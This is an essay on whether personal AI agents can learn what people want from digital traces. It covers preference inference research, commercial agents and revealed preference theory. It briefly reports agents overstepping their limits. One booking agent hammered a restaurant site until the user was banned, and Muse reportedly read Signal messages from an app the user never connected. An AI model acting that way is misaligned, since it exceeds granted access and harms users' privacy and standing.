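# Can Software Decide for You? The Limits of Inferring Preferences from Digital Traces

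## Software that decides for people, and the argument against trusting it

Software now books people's travel, reorders their groceries, drafts their replies and ranks what they read. To do this, it needs some idea of what each person wants, which comes mostly from records of what they have typed, clicked, bought and posted. The worry that such records are too limited a basis for deciding for anyone is about as old as software assistants themselves. Vyacheslav Polonski, then a doctoral candidate at the Oxford Internet Institute, expressed this worry as a story in *Algorithmic determinism and the limits of artificial intelligence* (2016). He published the essay in the last days before the 2016 US presidential election and asked readers to picture an ordinary day in 2020.

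A digital assistant wakes its owner, prepares breakfast, plays new songs that fit the owner's taste, and picks articles based on past reading and the length of the commute. When a news story mentions the coming election, the assistant recommends voting Democrat, using a model built on the owner's previously expressed views and data about other voters in the state. A message then appears on the owner's phone, offering to handle the paperwork and cast the vote. The owner taps "agree" and gets on with the day.

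Polonski granted that with enough data the assistant's recommendations could be more accurate and more personal than a close friend's. But it troubled him that the assistant bases them on what he called an algorithmic identity, assembled from measurable data points such as patterns of use, tastes, personality traits and the shape of a social network. All of this data describes the past, so the assistant gives "old answers to new questions". People behave differently at work, in a bar and in church, and some are trying out a new role or are unsure on a given day who they are. The assistant will still give them an answer based on their past behaviour. Polonski called this algorithmic determinism and expected it to make personal change harder, but a scenario cannot establish that claim about human behaviour.

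In one of his examples, neural networks trained on pictures of past US presidents predicted a win for Donald Trump. The pictures included no women, so the networks had no way to learn that a president's sex was irrelevant. Trump did win, but nobody would want to base a decision on that forecast. The example shows, though he may not have intended it to, that a prediction can be correct without having good grounds. A person who asks whether to trust software with a decision may be asking whether its predictions are accurate or whether they have good grounds.

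### Four things software can do for a person

"Deciding for someone" can mean many things. Suppose, for example, that a woman in London has to attend a conference in Edinburgh.

Software can act for a traveller in four ways. It carries out an instruction when she tells it to buy a seat on the ten o'clock train on Friday and it buys the seat. It recommends when she asks how best to make the trip and it ranks three trains and a flight for her to pick from. It chooses among options when she asks it to get her there by Friday evening for under £150, and it compares the trains with the flights and pays for one. Finally, it forms the judgement behind the choice when it works out for itself that she would rather arrive rested than save £40, that a night with her sister in York is worth the detour, or that she has travelled too much this month and should decline the trip. In this last case, nobody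 has given the software a standard for deciding, so it has to supply one.

"Thinking for someone" means choosing among the options and forming the judgement behind the choice. A calculator or a ticket machine does neither.

Following instructions, recommending and deciding do overlap. Even a plain instruction can leave the method to the software. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*, an explainer on personal agents, retells a CNN report about a New York venture capitalist who wanted a restaurant table. His agent chose to check the booking site Resy hundreds of times an hour, and Resy banned him. A recommendation can also be hard to tell from a decision when the software presents one option and one button. Polonski's voter formally accepts advice, but it is unclear whether the voter weighs anything.

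People probably hand judgement to software more often in small decisions than in anything like voting. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff described letting Meta's agent go through his inbox, find an important message he had missed, draft a reply and send it after they had edited it together. Ulanoff helped with the wording, but the software judged that this message, among all the others, deserved an answer.

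Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has a daughter who loves to bake. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that his agent plans personalised recipes for the two of them each weekend, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions while they bake. Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, objected to Fortune that this brings an AI into a family's most intimate moments, and asked what it was doing there that a loving father could not do, or would not want to. Her objection would apply even if the recipes were perfect, because it is mainly about who does the choosing.

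### Traces and preferences

The principal is the person an agent acts for. A digital trace is a record left by using a device or online service, such as a keystroke, click, search, purchase, post, or the time spent on a video. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, which is distinct from the act of choosing. For example, a traveller may prefer the train but fly because the trains are full.

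A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. If a traveler's last six trips were all on the cheapest flight, software can infer that she values a low price over comfort. A stated preference is one she reports herself, in words, a rating or a survey, such as saying that she hates flying. A considered preference is the one she would have with adequate information and options, and time to reflect. If she had seen the door-to-door times and known her dates a month ahead, she might have ranked the sleeper train first, though she has never taken it or mentioned it.

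What people buy, what they say they want, and what they would want on reflection can disagree. Purchases and remarks can both be logged, but a considered preference may leave no record, because it is what someone would want in conditions that may never have held. A remark typed to an agent is both a stated preference and a digital trace, so any account on which an agent merely counts clicks is a caricature.

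### The agents on sale in late 2026

Polonski saw two obstacles to his scenario in 2016. Companies kept personal data in separate databases with no common standard for exchanging it, and most people would not risk their relationships and reputation for a slight gain in productivity. Both obstacles are smaller now. Several large technology companies offer a personal agent, meaning software that can use a person's accounts and data to carry out multi-step tasks for them.

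The best-known example is Meta's Muse, which launched on 8 September (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). People talk to it in what looks like a text thread, and it runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists booking travel, filling in forms, negotiating and selling a car among Muse's tasks. The agent keeps working after the user closes the app, but asks for approval before sending an email or making a purchase. Muse was first available in the United States and reached Britain in late November.

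Meta's AI agent, Muse, asks for access to a lot of personal data. The Week's *Muse*, a profile from the week the app launched in Britain, reports that it first requests email and calendar, and that it also needs the address book, bank account and credit card to work at full capacity. Meta says users decide which apps to connect and how much access each connection gives, but users may not always know what access they have given. A Reuters investigation, which appeared in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, drew on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. Muse had reminded one of them to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had never connected. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta called the cases isolated and said the agent can reach other apps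 only through permissions that people explicitly grant, but Reuters, working with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, reproduced the access to Signal messages.

The agent uses this access to build a profile of the user. Chatbots keep a limited record of past conversations, whereas a personal agent, as Hindustan Times explains, keeps a long-running record of the user's preferences and the kinds of task they delegate. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) promises a "memory of how you like things done" that stays the same across the app and WhatsApp, and says that Muse can act on details a person has mentioned only once. A friend's dietary restriction is worth remembering after one mention, but a passing complaint about a hotel may not be, and a single mention looks much the same in both cases.

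The chip-maker NVIDIA has published an example for developers that shows what such a memory can contain. One part holds knowledge about people, projects, priorities and working patterns. The other is a separate database for the fourth kind of delegation, forming the judgement. It holds what the company calls judgment, meaning whether an item needs attention, where it ranks and whether the user ignored it.

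The rivals work similarly. OpenAI announced its dots on 29 September. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that they can connect to more than 4,000 apps and that an idle dot keeps researching in the background, where it can read but not send or change anything. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. Its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, promises assistants that "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before anyone asks. In one example, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

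Anthropic presented Duet on 21 October for professionals and small businesses. It inherits the memory a user has built up with Claude, the company's chatbot. At the end of November, Expansión's *Las diferentes "razas" de agentes de IA* (2026) described Duet as a preview with a waiting list in the United States. With permission, Google's Gemini Tasks can pay bills by logging in with the user's saved passwords. A screen recording is about as full a digital trace as office work can leave. According to Blaze Media's *What exactly are AI agents, and how much can you trust them?*, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot can record a user's screen to learn a procedure and then repeat it as the user would.

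Of these products, Muse has the clearest usage figures. The market intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimated about 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks, Reuters counted more than 10 million by mid-November, and The Week gave 11 million for the United States and Canada later that month. Fewer people use it regularly. Internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, from a few weeks after the launch, show that over 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week and over 4 million used it in any way. None of these counts separates people who have Muse carry out errands from people who let it choose. They do show that millions of people will try giving software the kind of access Polonski thought they would refuse.

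### The argument in five premises

The case against letting such software decide draws on several literatures, and its parts are easier to examine apart. It runs as follows.

1. The software's information about its principal comes mainly from digital traces.
2. Digital traces cover only part of a person's life.
3. Recorded behaviour does not settle what the person wants.
4. What a person wants changes over time, partly because of the software.
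5. Deciding for someone requires both knowing what that person wants and having the standing to decide.

Therefore, digital traces alone do not justify letting software decide for someone.

The traveller's agent has her inbox, her calendar and her past bookings (premise 1). It has no record of the walk on which she told her sister that she meant to give up flying (premise 2). The six cheap flights on file fit a love of bargains, an empty bank account or an employer's travel policy equally well (premise 3). Since the last of those flights, she may have had a child, or an agent's repeated bookings may have led her to think of herself as someone who flies (premise 4).

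Premise 5 is a different kind of premise because it concerns standing, the authority to make a decision, which knowledge does not automatically bring. A neighbour of thirty years might predict exactly which hotel she would pick and still have no authority to book it. Software engineers make a narrower version of this point. In NVIDIA's example, the agent's memory might show that a colleague prefers the messaging service Slack. The agent can then suggest Slack, but sending the message still depends on credentials, permissions and the user's approval. "Context can inform an action, but it cannot authorize one," the company writes. Authorisation here means that the system permits the action. An agent with valid passwords may still lack standing in the sense of premise 5, which is being entitled to make the decision.

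The middle premises all concern knowledge, but the problems they describe would need different fixes. More connected accounts and more sensors could narrow the gaps in coverage. They would help little with the six cheap flights, where the record is complete but hard to interpret. Even a full profile that was right in March needs new evidence by December.

The demand for standing does not depend on any of this. If traces predicted every choice perfectly, premises 2 to 4 would be much weaker, but premise 5 would still require some source of authority. So a defender of personal agents must show both that the software knows enough and that it is entitled to decide. Polonski's essay is almost entirely about the first point. Yet his ballot story seems to get much of its force from the second, because he had already allowed that the assistant probably knows what is best for its owner. Voting by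 proxy would trouble many people even if the proxy guessed right.

The conclusion applies only to software that decides from digital traces alone. An agent can still book the ten o'clock train, because a principal who names the train has already made the decision. A principal can also answer the agent's questions and authorize it to make some decisions but not others. As it stands, the argument gives no reason to refuse an agent that has good answers and real authority, since that agent would have more than traces to go on.

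## What keyboards and social media record about a person

Digital traces cover only part of a person's life, and people disagree about whether the missing part matters. The traces are nothing like a random sample of that life. A pollster can get a decent estimate of a country's views from a thousand voters if they are chosen at random, but whether an event leaves a trace depends on what the person was doing, who had the device, and whom the writer expected to read the result. Collecting more traces of the same kind does not fill these gaps, and it can make matters worse by increasing the software's confidence in a picture that is wrong in the same way as before.

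Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, sorts traces by whether people meant to leave them. In the Columbia Magazine interview *What Your Digital Footprint Says About You*, she calls posts, playlists and followed accounts identity claims, because people use them to announce who they are. Card payments, searches and phone location data are behavioural residue, which people leave without much thought. Residue has faults too, although it sounds more honest than identity claims.

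### Gaps, errands and audiences

A woman might pay cash for her vegetables at a street market and have a supermarket deliver only what is too heavy to carry. Her order history then consists of cat litter, tinned tomatoes and mineral water. An agent that uses it to plan her meals will infer that she hardly eats anything fresh, although every entry is correct. *Linking Human And Machine Behavior*, a paper on the quality of training data, points out that missing data strictly limits what software can learn about someone, though statistical inference can sometimes supply an unknown feature. In her case, the software would have to rely on other customers with similar orders, so it would attribute their typical diet to her.

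Missing data can also be mistaken for a fact about the person. *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* (Mion, 2026) reports that twenty-six Meta employees are suing the company over its layoffs, claiming that it relied on AI and a log of keystrokes to single out staff on medical or parental leave. Nobody has proved this. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone had earlier said that the company would not use the keystrokes it collects for AI training in performance reviews, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. Still, monitoring could have such an effect without anyone intending it. A parent at home with a newborn types nothing into a work laptop, so her keystroke count looks the same as that of someone who is slacking.

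Some of a person's digital traces reflect other people. A forty-year-old man who orders incontinence pads and looks up walk-in baths for his father leaves traces like those of an eighty-year-old. A language model made a related mistake in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025), where it wrote statements about people based on their inboxes. One participant found a statement, made with fairly high confidence, about an interest they did not have. The statement was based on a phishing email.

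Posts have a different problem, because people write them for an audience. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a finding that more active users of social networks come across as more open, conscientious and extraverted online than they are offline. Posts can still be useful evidence. *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, a study of status updates in China, reviews research in which strangers accurately judged people's openness and conscientiousness from their Facebook profiles. But software can make mistakes when it treats a post as an instruction. A woman who posts about marathons may sincerely want her friends to see her as a runner but not want software to set a 6 a.m. alarm for a run.

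Behavioural residue, such as a card statement, is less shaped by self-presentation because people don't produce it for readers. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a systematic review, explains that personality researchers value it for that reason, but adds that inference becomes much harder when people try to pass as someone else. People also hold back when they know they are being recorded. A man who worries about his insurance may ask a pharmacist about chest pains rather than search for them online.

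Some people leave far more digital traces than others. A translator who works on a laptop produces more in a morning than a roofer does in a week. Research also tends to study people who leave many traces. Shaikh and colleagues tested their email profiles on 18 people with Gmail accounts, most of them recruited from an academic institution. Their median age was 26, and all but one had a degree. We can't assume that profiles would be as accurate for a roofer as they are for people like these.

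### One click, and five clicks by a nephew

A small calculation shows how these faults lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose a news app estimates whether each user is a football fan, and one in ten users is. When the app shows a match report, fans click it with probability 0.5 and everyone else with probability 0.2, perhaps out of boredom or because they like the photograph.

Take 1,000 users who see the report. The 100 fans produce 50 clicks and the 900 others produce 180. Fans therefore account for 50 of 230 clicks, or in the notation of probability theory:

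P(fan | click) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.05 / 0.23 ≈ 0.22

The click more than doubles the probability that the user is a fan, from 10% to about 22%, but the user is still probably not one. People who find this surprising tend to consider only how much more likely fans are to click, and forget that non-fans outnumber fans.

If the same person makes every click and decides afresh each time, each click multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The odds start at 1 to 9, so the probability reaches 41% after two clicks and 92% after five.

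Suppose a woman's ten-year-old nephew visits and opens five football match reports in a row on her tablet. The app puts the probability that she is a fan at 92%, although she can't stand football. It counted the clicks as five separate pieces of evidence about her, but they all resulted from the nephew's visit and were evidence about him.

An app could allow for visitors. Say there is a 5% chance on any afternoon that a visitor who loves football has the tablet and opens every report. Five clicks out of five then have a probability of about 0.080 if the owner is a fan and 0.050 if she isn't. These are close because a visitor is the most likely explanation either way. The probability that she is a fan is then about 15%, lower than the 22% after a single click in the simple version. On these assumptions, clicking on all five reports should make the app less sure that she is a fan than a single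 click would.

After the nephew goes home, his aunt ignores the match reports, and each ignored report multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.8. In the simple version, she has to ignore ten of them before the estimate falls back below 10%. If the app logs clicks but not what people scroll past, the estimate never falls. Separate profiles for members of a household would help, but only if the ten-year-old remembers to switch to his own.

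### What researchers could tell from Facebook likes

Still, there is a good deal of evidence that partial records reveal a lot. The classic studies are more than ten years old and used Facebook Likes, which users click to show that they approve of a page, a post or a band. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) drew on over 58,000 volunteers, who provided their Likes, demographic profiles and psychometric test results.

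*Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a method that is simple by today's standards. The researchers began with a table of about 55,000 Likes, with a 1 wherever a user had liked something. They then used a standard technique called singular value decomposition to compress the table into 100 components, which are roughly patterns of Likes that tend to go together. They used each person's components to predict characteristics that the person had reported separately.

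The model told Democrats from Republicans correctly in 85% of cases, homosexual from heterosexual men in 88%, and African Americans from Caucasian Americans in 95%. For openness to experience, one of the Big Five personality traits, its predictions matched people's test scores almost as closely as two scores from the same person match when they take a standard test twice. The percentages describe how well the model separates two groups. When it guesses that someone belongs to a small group, the chance that it is right also depends on the group's size, as with the football fans.

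Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, then compared the computer's judgements with those of people who knew the volunteers. The sample was 86,220 people who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated with the volunteers' own answers at r = 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the judgements of their Facebook friends at r = 0.49. Only a spouse came close to matching the computer, according to Stanford University (2015). Youyou and colleagues also found that the computer's judgements predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' judgements did. For some outcomes they were also better predictors than the volunteers' own self-ratings, which counts against the view that traces are a poor substitute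 for asking people.

*Toward Psychoinformatics*, a paper on computer science in psychology, reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 for the Big Five in the 2013 study and calculates that a correlation of 0.40 means Likes and test results share 16% of their variance. By the same arithmetic, the computer's 0.56 corresponds to about 31% and the friends' 0.49 to 24%, so most of the variation between people remains unexplained in both cases. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in the paper on explainable AI cited above, pooled later work on social media and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

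Even from an incomplete record, predictions like these can reveal facts that people never typed and prefer to keep private. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, studied 2,623 Americans whose incomes were representative of the country. Likes and status updates predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43, and they improved predictions that already used the usual demographic facts.

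Matz is wary of what companies and governments might do with such predictions, but she also argues that they could help people. She told Columbia Magazine that someone who understands what motivates a person to buy also understands what would motivate that person not to, and her own research has used this to help people save. She would also like Facebook to let her see the feed of a fifty-year-old Republican farmer in Ohio, whose daily life she cannot picture, although she suspects that few people would use such a feature often. Wu Youyou went further in the University of Cambridge's announcement of the 2015 study, suggesting that people may choose to add this kind of analysis to their intuitions when making important life decisions.

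In these proposals, a person still sets the goal or makes the decision. The saver has already decided to save, and the profile helps find a message that works on her. Matz and Youyou make a good case for using predictions as advice or as a means to a chosen end, but that case does not extend to letting software form the judgement.

### From a trait to a decision

A personality trait describes how someone compares with other people, so it doesn't by itself show which option she would prefer on a particular occasion. Suppose the conference traveller's agent correctly infers that she is more extraverted than four people in five. To rank the hostel with the lively bar above the quiet hotel, the agent must also assume something about what extraverts want when they travel for work, and that assumption can be false even when the personality score is right.

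A trait is also a kind of average over many occasions. A woman who scores high in openness may try more new restaurants in a year than her neighbours do, but tonight she wants the Italian place on the corner because her father is visiting and has a bad knee. That is consistent with her score, but the score doesn't help choose tonight's restaurant.

Wrong guesses also matter less to an advertiser than to a principal whose agent acts on them. Columbia Magazine's interviewer mentions a mortgage company that advertises to people who spend a lot of time looking at property listings. Many of them will be looking out of boredom or curiosity and will scroll past the ad, but the company can still make money because enough of the others need a mortgage. A modest correlation can be very useful to an advertiser, who gets the average result over thousands of guesses, but almost useless to a principal,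 who has to live with the one guess her agent made about her.

This objection is weaker for choices that recur in much the same form. If a traveller has taken an aisle seat on thirty flights, her agent can book another without understanding her personality, and an occasional mistake will do little harm. The objection is strongest for decisions that are rare or that depend on circumstances missing from the record, including many of the decisions people care about most.

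Language models have made it possible to aim at the occasion itself. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a model to infer what someone is trying to do at the moment. The model observes a series of actions, writes down several hypotheses about the person's goal, and attaches a probability to each. The calculation has the same form as the one for the football fans:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

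The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how likely the actions would be if the person had that goal, and the second is how plausible the goal was beforehand. If someone setting a table picks up a second plate, goals that need two plates become more probable, and a helper can fetch the matching tableware. Training rewards the model for hypotheses that make the observed actions likely, and also for keeping several hypotheses open so that it does not settle on one too early.

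In tests in a simulated household and in a grid world where a person wants to join two coloured blocks, small models trained this way outperformed the other methods and needed less computation than those that work through the full calculation each time. In a further study, the model assisted human users. However, the training rewards explanations that fit behaviour and needs no information about what people actually wanted. With a handful of blocks on a grid, few goals fit a person's route for long. But someone comparing flats online at midnight could be planning to move, planning to leave a partner, or unable to sleep.

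### General User Models

Software that observes the whole screen could fill gaps in the record, because a screen shows email, messages, documents, shopping and music together. It should therefore give a much fuller picture of the person it acts for than software that counts Likes. Shaikh and colleagues built such software, which produces what they call a General User Model in five steps. The model consists of plain sentences about a person, each with a confidence score.

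1. It observes. A program takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and a model that handles both images and text transcribes what is on the screen and describes what the user did.
2. It audits. A language model asks what kind of information this is, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether the user would expect to share it. If the user types a banking password, this step is supposed to block the observation.
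3. It proposes. The model first writes out its reasoning and then a statement. Shaikh, the first author, kept switching between his draft and a video about ice cream, and the model proposed that he periodically views ice cream recipes while writing. It gave this a confidence of 6 out of 10, and a second score for how quickly the statement would go out of date.
4. It retrieves. The software searches for earlier statements on similar subjects, giving preference to recent ones.
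5. It revises. If new evidence supports or contradicts an old statement, the model rewrites the statement and gives it a new confidence score.

In the paper's example of the last step, the statement about viewing recipes had a confidence score of 6, as did a new statement that the user had messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model merged them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the score to 10. The colleague may have asked for the recipes, and sharing them does not show distraction as watching a video in the middle of a sentence does. Shaikh may have been distracted, but the two observations also fit other explanations, so they don't justify a score of 10.

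For the main test, the 18 participants each exported 200 recent emails and judged the statements that the software produced from them. They rated 76% of the statements accurate, including every one with a confidence of 10. When the confidence scores were wrong, they were usually too low, which is better than too high if an agent is going to act on them. Versions of the software without the retrieval step, or without both retrieval and revision, were about as accurate, but participants liked their statements less. Removing retrieval alone also made the confidence scores match the statements' accuracy less closely.

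These numbers measure whether what the software wrote was true. They don't measure how much it left out, because participants had no list of the important things about themselves to check it against. A profile containing only true but trivial details, such as someone's frequent flyer miles and unread newsletters, could score 100%. One participant wrote that the emails in the account were "not representative of my life", and Shaikh and colleagues traced many of the errors to this problem. Some profiles focused on one hobby, a recent purchase or the person's finances because that was what the inbox contained.

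Shaikh and colleagues built Gumbo, an assistant that works from screenshots, and had five people use it for five days. It found useful things to do without being asked, and two of the five wanted to keep it afterwards. All five were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, so the trial is encouraging but limited evidence. In one case, Gumbo detected a wedding invitation on Shaikh's screen, inferred that he was short of money and needed a suit, and looked for somewhere to rent one. Gumbo is meant to take only steps the user can undo, so it would stop before placing the order.

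Gumbo also has to judge when a suggestion is worth an interruption, and the rule for this is a neat piece of mathematics. Let P be the probability that the user will value the suggestion, B the benefit if so, F the cost of bothering the user for nothing, and M the cost of staying silent about something useful. Interrupting has an expected value of P × B − (1 − P) × F, and staying silent has one of −P × M. Interrupting is better when

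P > F / (B + F + M)

If the benefit is 6, the harm of a needless interruption is 3 and the harm of a missed chance is 1, Gumbo should speak up whenever P is above 0.3. The formula is correct, but a language model estimates all four numbers from the same profile, and the formula can't protect against a mistake that affects all of them. For example, if the profile wrongly lists the user as looking for a new job, the software will overestimate both the chance that she wants help with applications and the good it would do her.

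### From what people do to why they do it

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior Latticing* that General User Models can describe a person's habits accurately and still miss what the habits are for. They relate this to what Jon Kleinberg and colleagues call the inversion problem, in which software models behaviour but not the mental state behind it. The system in *Behavior Latticing* tries to infer motives. A language model first writes plain observations for each day or conversation, based on the same kind of screenshots or on a person's conversations with a chatbot.

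Then the model looks for observations that contradict each other, are in tension or keep recurring, and writes an "insight" about the motive that might connect them. One observation can support several insights. The software then repeats the step on insights from different days, so the final layer holds insights that span several days. Each lists the contexts in which it should apply and the evidence for it. The method is named after this web of connections.

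In the paper's running example, a student called Amy asks a chatbot to make her draft more theoretically grounded, then complains that the new version is too pretentious. The system first infers that she wants AI to speed up her writing but has a strong voice of her own. With more evidence, it infers that she wants to show theoretical sophistication and worries about seeming inaccessible, at least when she presents academic work.

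In another example from the paper, a user juggles administrative tasks. This suggests that she takes on too much if she has also volunteered for extra duties in the lab, or that she is procrastinating if she has a pile of unfinished priorities. If she volunteered in a corridor but her unfinished work is on the screen, the software has evidence only for procrastination. Missing observations can change how the recorded ones are interpreted, and the problem grows as the software moves from describing behaviour to explaining it.

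Zhao and colleagues tested the insights with nine people who had recorded their screens for at least four days. Each person rated equal numbers of insights and statements from a General User Model on a scale from −3 to +3, giving 174 ratings in total. The insights averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, compared with −0.37 for the General User Model's statements. The General User Model's statements scored higher on accuracy, averaging 1.72 compared with 1.30 for the insights.

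The difference in accuracy just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08), and Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method adds depth without sacrificing accuracy. Nine raters are too few to establish that, because a study of this size can easily miss a real loss. The researchers had expected a loss, since interpreting facts is riskier than reporting them. Some errors also matter more than others. Wrongly recording that someone avoids decisions about her career could affect everything an agent does for her, whereas wrongly recording that she uses a certain website to time her work sessions would have little effect.

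Twelve other people then took part in a trial of Dawn, an agent that uses the insights. Dawn observed their screens for at least four days and proposed actions for 35 tasks. A comparison agent that had only the facts relevant to each task also made proposals. The trial produced 140 ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's proposals scored 4.60 for addressing the person's underlying needs, against 3.84 for the other agent's, and both averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness. When one participant was writing a report on AI and social media, the comparison agent offered an outline. Dawn offered to divide the project into small tasks with planned breaks, because it had inferred that she switches between apps when her work feels uncertain.

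Some people were impressed by how well the system understood them. One said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of its conclusions. Others found mistakes that more data of the same kind might not fix. One woman, whom the system had observed during spring break, said its insights fitted who she was that week. The system told a man who enjoyed cooking with friends that this was in tension with his research. He agreed, but the system had treated the cooking as the problem, and for a moment he wondered whether his life was in disarray. Observation can show that two activities compete for a person's evenings, but deciding which should give way requires a judgement about what that person's life is for.

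Richer records do help. Dawn's suggestions suited people's needs better because it had a record of more of their lives and had looked for reasons. But a screen recorder still misses whatever happens away from the screen, and Zhao and colleagues expect that some context will always be unavailable to an outside observer. Privacy protections create more gaps. Gumbo's audit step tries to keep out passwords and other sensitive financial information, and Dawn does not save screenshots that contain sensitive web addresses. Most users would want such protections, but they mean that the software may have the least information about matters where a mistake would be serious.

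### Learning how a task is done

Meta's attempt to record its own staff shows that two quite different kinds of learning can start from the same keystrokes. In April 2026 the company told employees about the Model Capability Initiative, which was meant to train AI agents. According to The Decoder, the software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites on US employees' computers and took occasional screenshots. According to an internal announcement reported in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), AI models were good at research and coding but still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson told Fox News, for *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*, that the models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers.

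Keystrokes are excellent evidence of how to use software. Everyone chooses an item from a dropdown menu in much the same way, so a model can learn from thousands of employees, and averaging removes any one person's odd habits. It is also easy to test the model by checking whether the form goes through.

Neither of these advantages applies to learning what a person wants. People differ, so an average over thousands of Meta employees may describe none of them, let alone a retired teacher in Leeds. And a website doesn't return an error message when an agent books a flight that its user would rather not take. An agent could learn from Meta's recordings how to complete any booking form on the web without getting any closer to knowing whether the teacher wants to go.

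A recording of someone using a computer mixes procedure with choice. When an employee opens a menu and picks "economy", the recording shows both how the menu works and what the employee picked. Software that learns the procedure by imitation may learn the choice along with it. The same could happen with an agent that records one user's screen to repeat a task as that user would. The recording does not mark which steps belong to the method and which were a choice for that day, so someone has to decide.

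Meta's employee tracking programme did not last long. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* reported that employees could not opt out. More than 1,800 of them signed a petition against it, and some worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. In June, according to Business Standard, Meta let them pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. Then an engineer discovered that the data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company, and Meta halted the collection. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported the halt on 22 June. The programme was still suspended two months later. Meta has said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned, but has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings.

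The pause button would have done little harm to the original purpose, since a model can learn about dropdown menus from the hours when nobody minds being recorded. It would do more harm to a profile of a person. If an employee switches off the software to read a message from her doctor, and later books a cheap flight home with the software running, the record will show the booking accurately but not why she needed to go.

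## Why a choice does not settle what someone wants

Even with a complete log of a person's choices, including every option she turned down, software would still have to infer what she wanted from what she chose. Economists have worked on that problem since 1938, when Paul Samuelson published the paper that began revealed preference theory.

Economists in Samuelson's day explained purchases by preferences, or by "utility", which nobody knew how to measure. Samuelson wanted to replace both with conditions on behaviour that anyone could check. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how his successors instead kept preferences and found ways to calculate them from choices. A personal agent has to do roughly the same thing.

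### What the weak axiom rules out

Economists call Samuelson's condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person picks x from a menu that also offers y, she never picks y from a menu that also offers x. Write c(S) for her choice from menu S, and let x and y be different options. Then:

If c(S) = x, y is in S, and x is in T, then c(T) ≠ y.

Samuelson was thinking of shoppers, whose menu is everything they can afford at current prices, but the condition can be applied to any menu. Here are two travellers choosing from every combination of a train, a flight and a coach.

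| Menu | Ann picks | Ben picks |
|---|---|---|
| Train, flight | Train | Train |
| Flight, coach | Flight | Flight |
| Train, coach | Train | Train |
| Train, flight, coach | Train | Flight |

Ann satisfies the axiom because her four choices all fit one ranking, with the train first and the coach last. Ben violates it because he takes the train when the flight is the only alternative, but takes the flight when a coach is also available. No fixed ranking of the three options can produce both choices.

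A violation of the weak axiom is a useful warning, but the absence of one proves little when the log covers few menus. A traveller who has only ever chosen between two options at a time might have taken the train over the flight, the flight over the coach, and the coach over the train. Her preferences seem to run in a circle, yet she has not violated the weak axiom, because no pair came up twice. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced a stronger condition that rules out such circles.

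Even when someone meets the stronger condition, their choices can leave many rankings possible. Suppose Ann can also take a sleeper train or her own car, so that she has five options, which can be ranked in 120 ways. Her log shows that she picked the day train over the flight and the coach, and once picked the flight over the coach. This fixes the order of those three and leaves 20 rankings. The day train comes first in 12 of them, the sleeper in four and the car in four. Booking the day train is a sensible guess, but the log doesn't rule out that she would like the sleeper best.

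Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function, which gives each option a score, from any finite set of purchases that passes a consistency test of this kind. Other functions will usually fit the same purchases. In 1982 Hal Varian developed practical methods from this result, including ways to find the comparisons that hold under every fitting function. To predict choices from new menus, economists usually assume that the function has a certain mathematical form and estimate it from the choices they have. So when an agent extends its predictions from three familiar options to a fourth, it relies partly on the traveller's history and partly on an assumption that somebody else made.

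### Manners, beliefs and a train on page two

The economist Amartya Sen doubted that sensible choices had to be consistent with one another. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he described a dinner guest who finds one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it but takes nothing, out of politeness. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. These choices violate the weak axiom because she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second, yet both are reasonable. A software agent with a record of only the first choice might infer that she doesn't want apples and stop ordering them.

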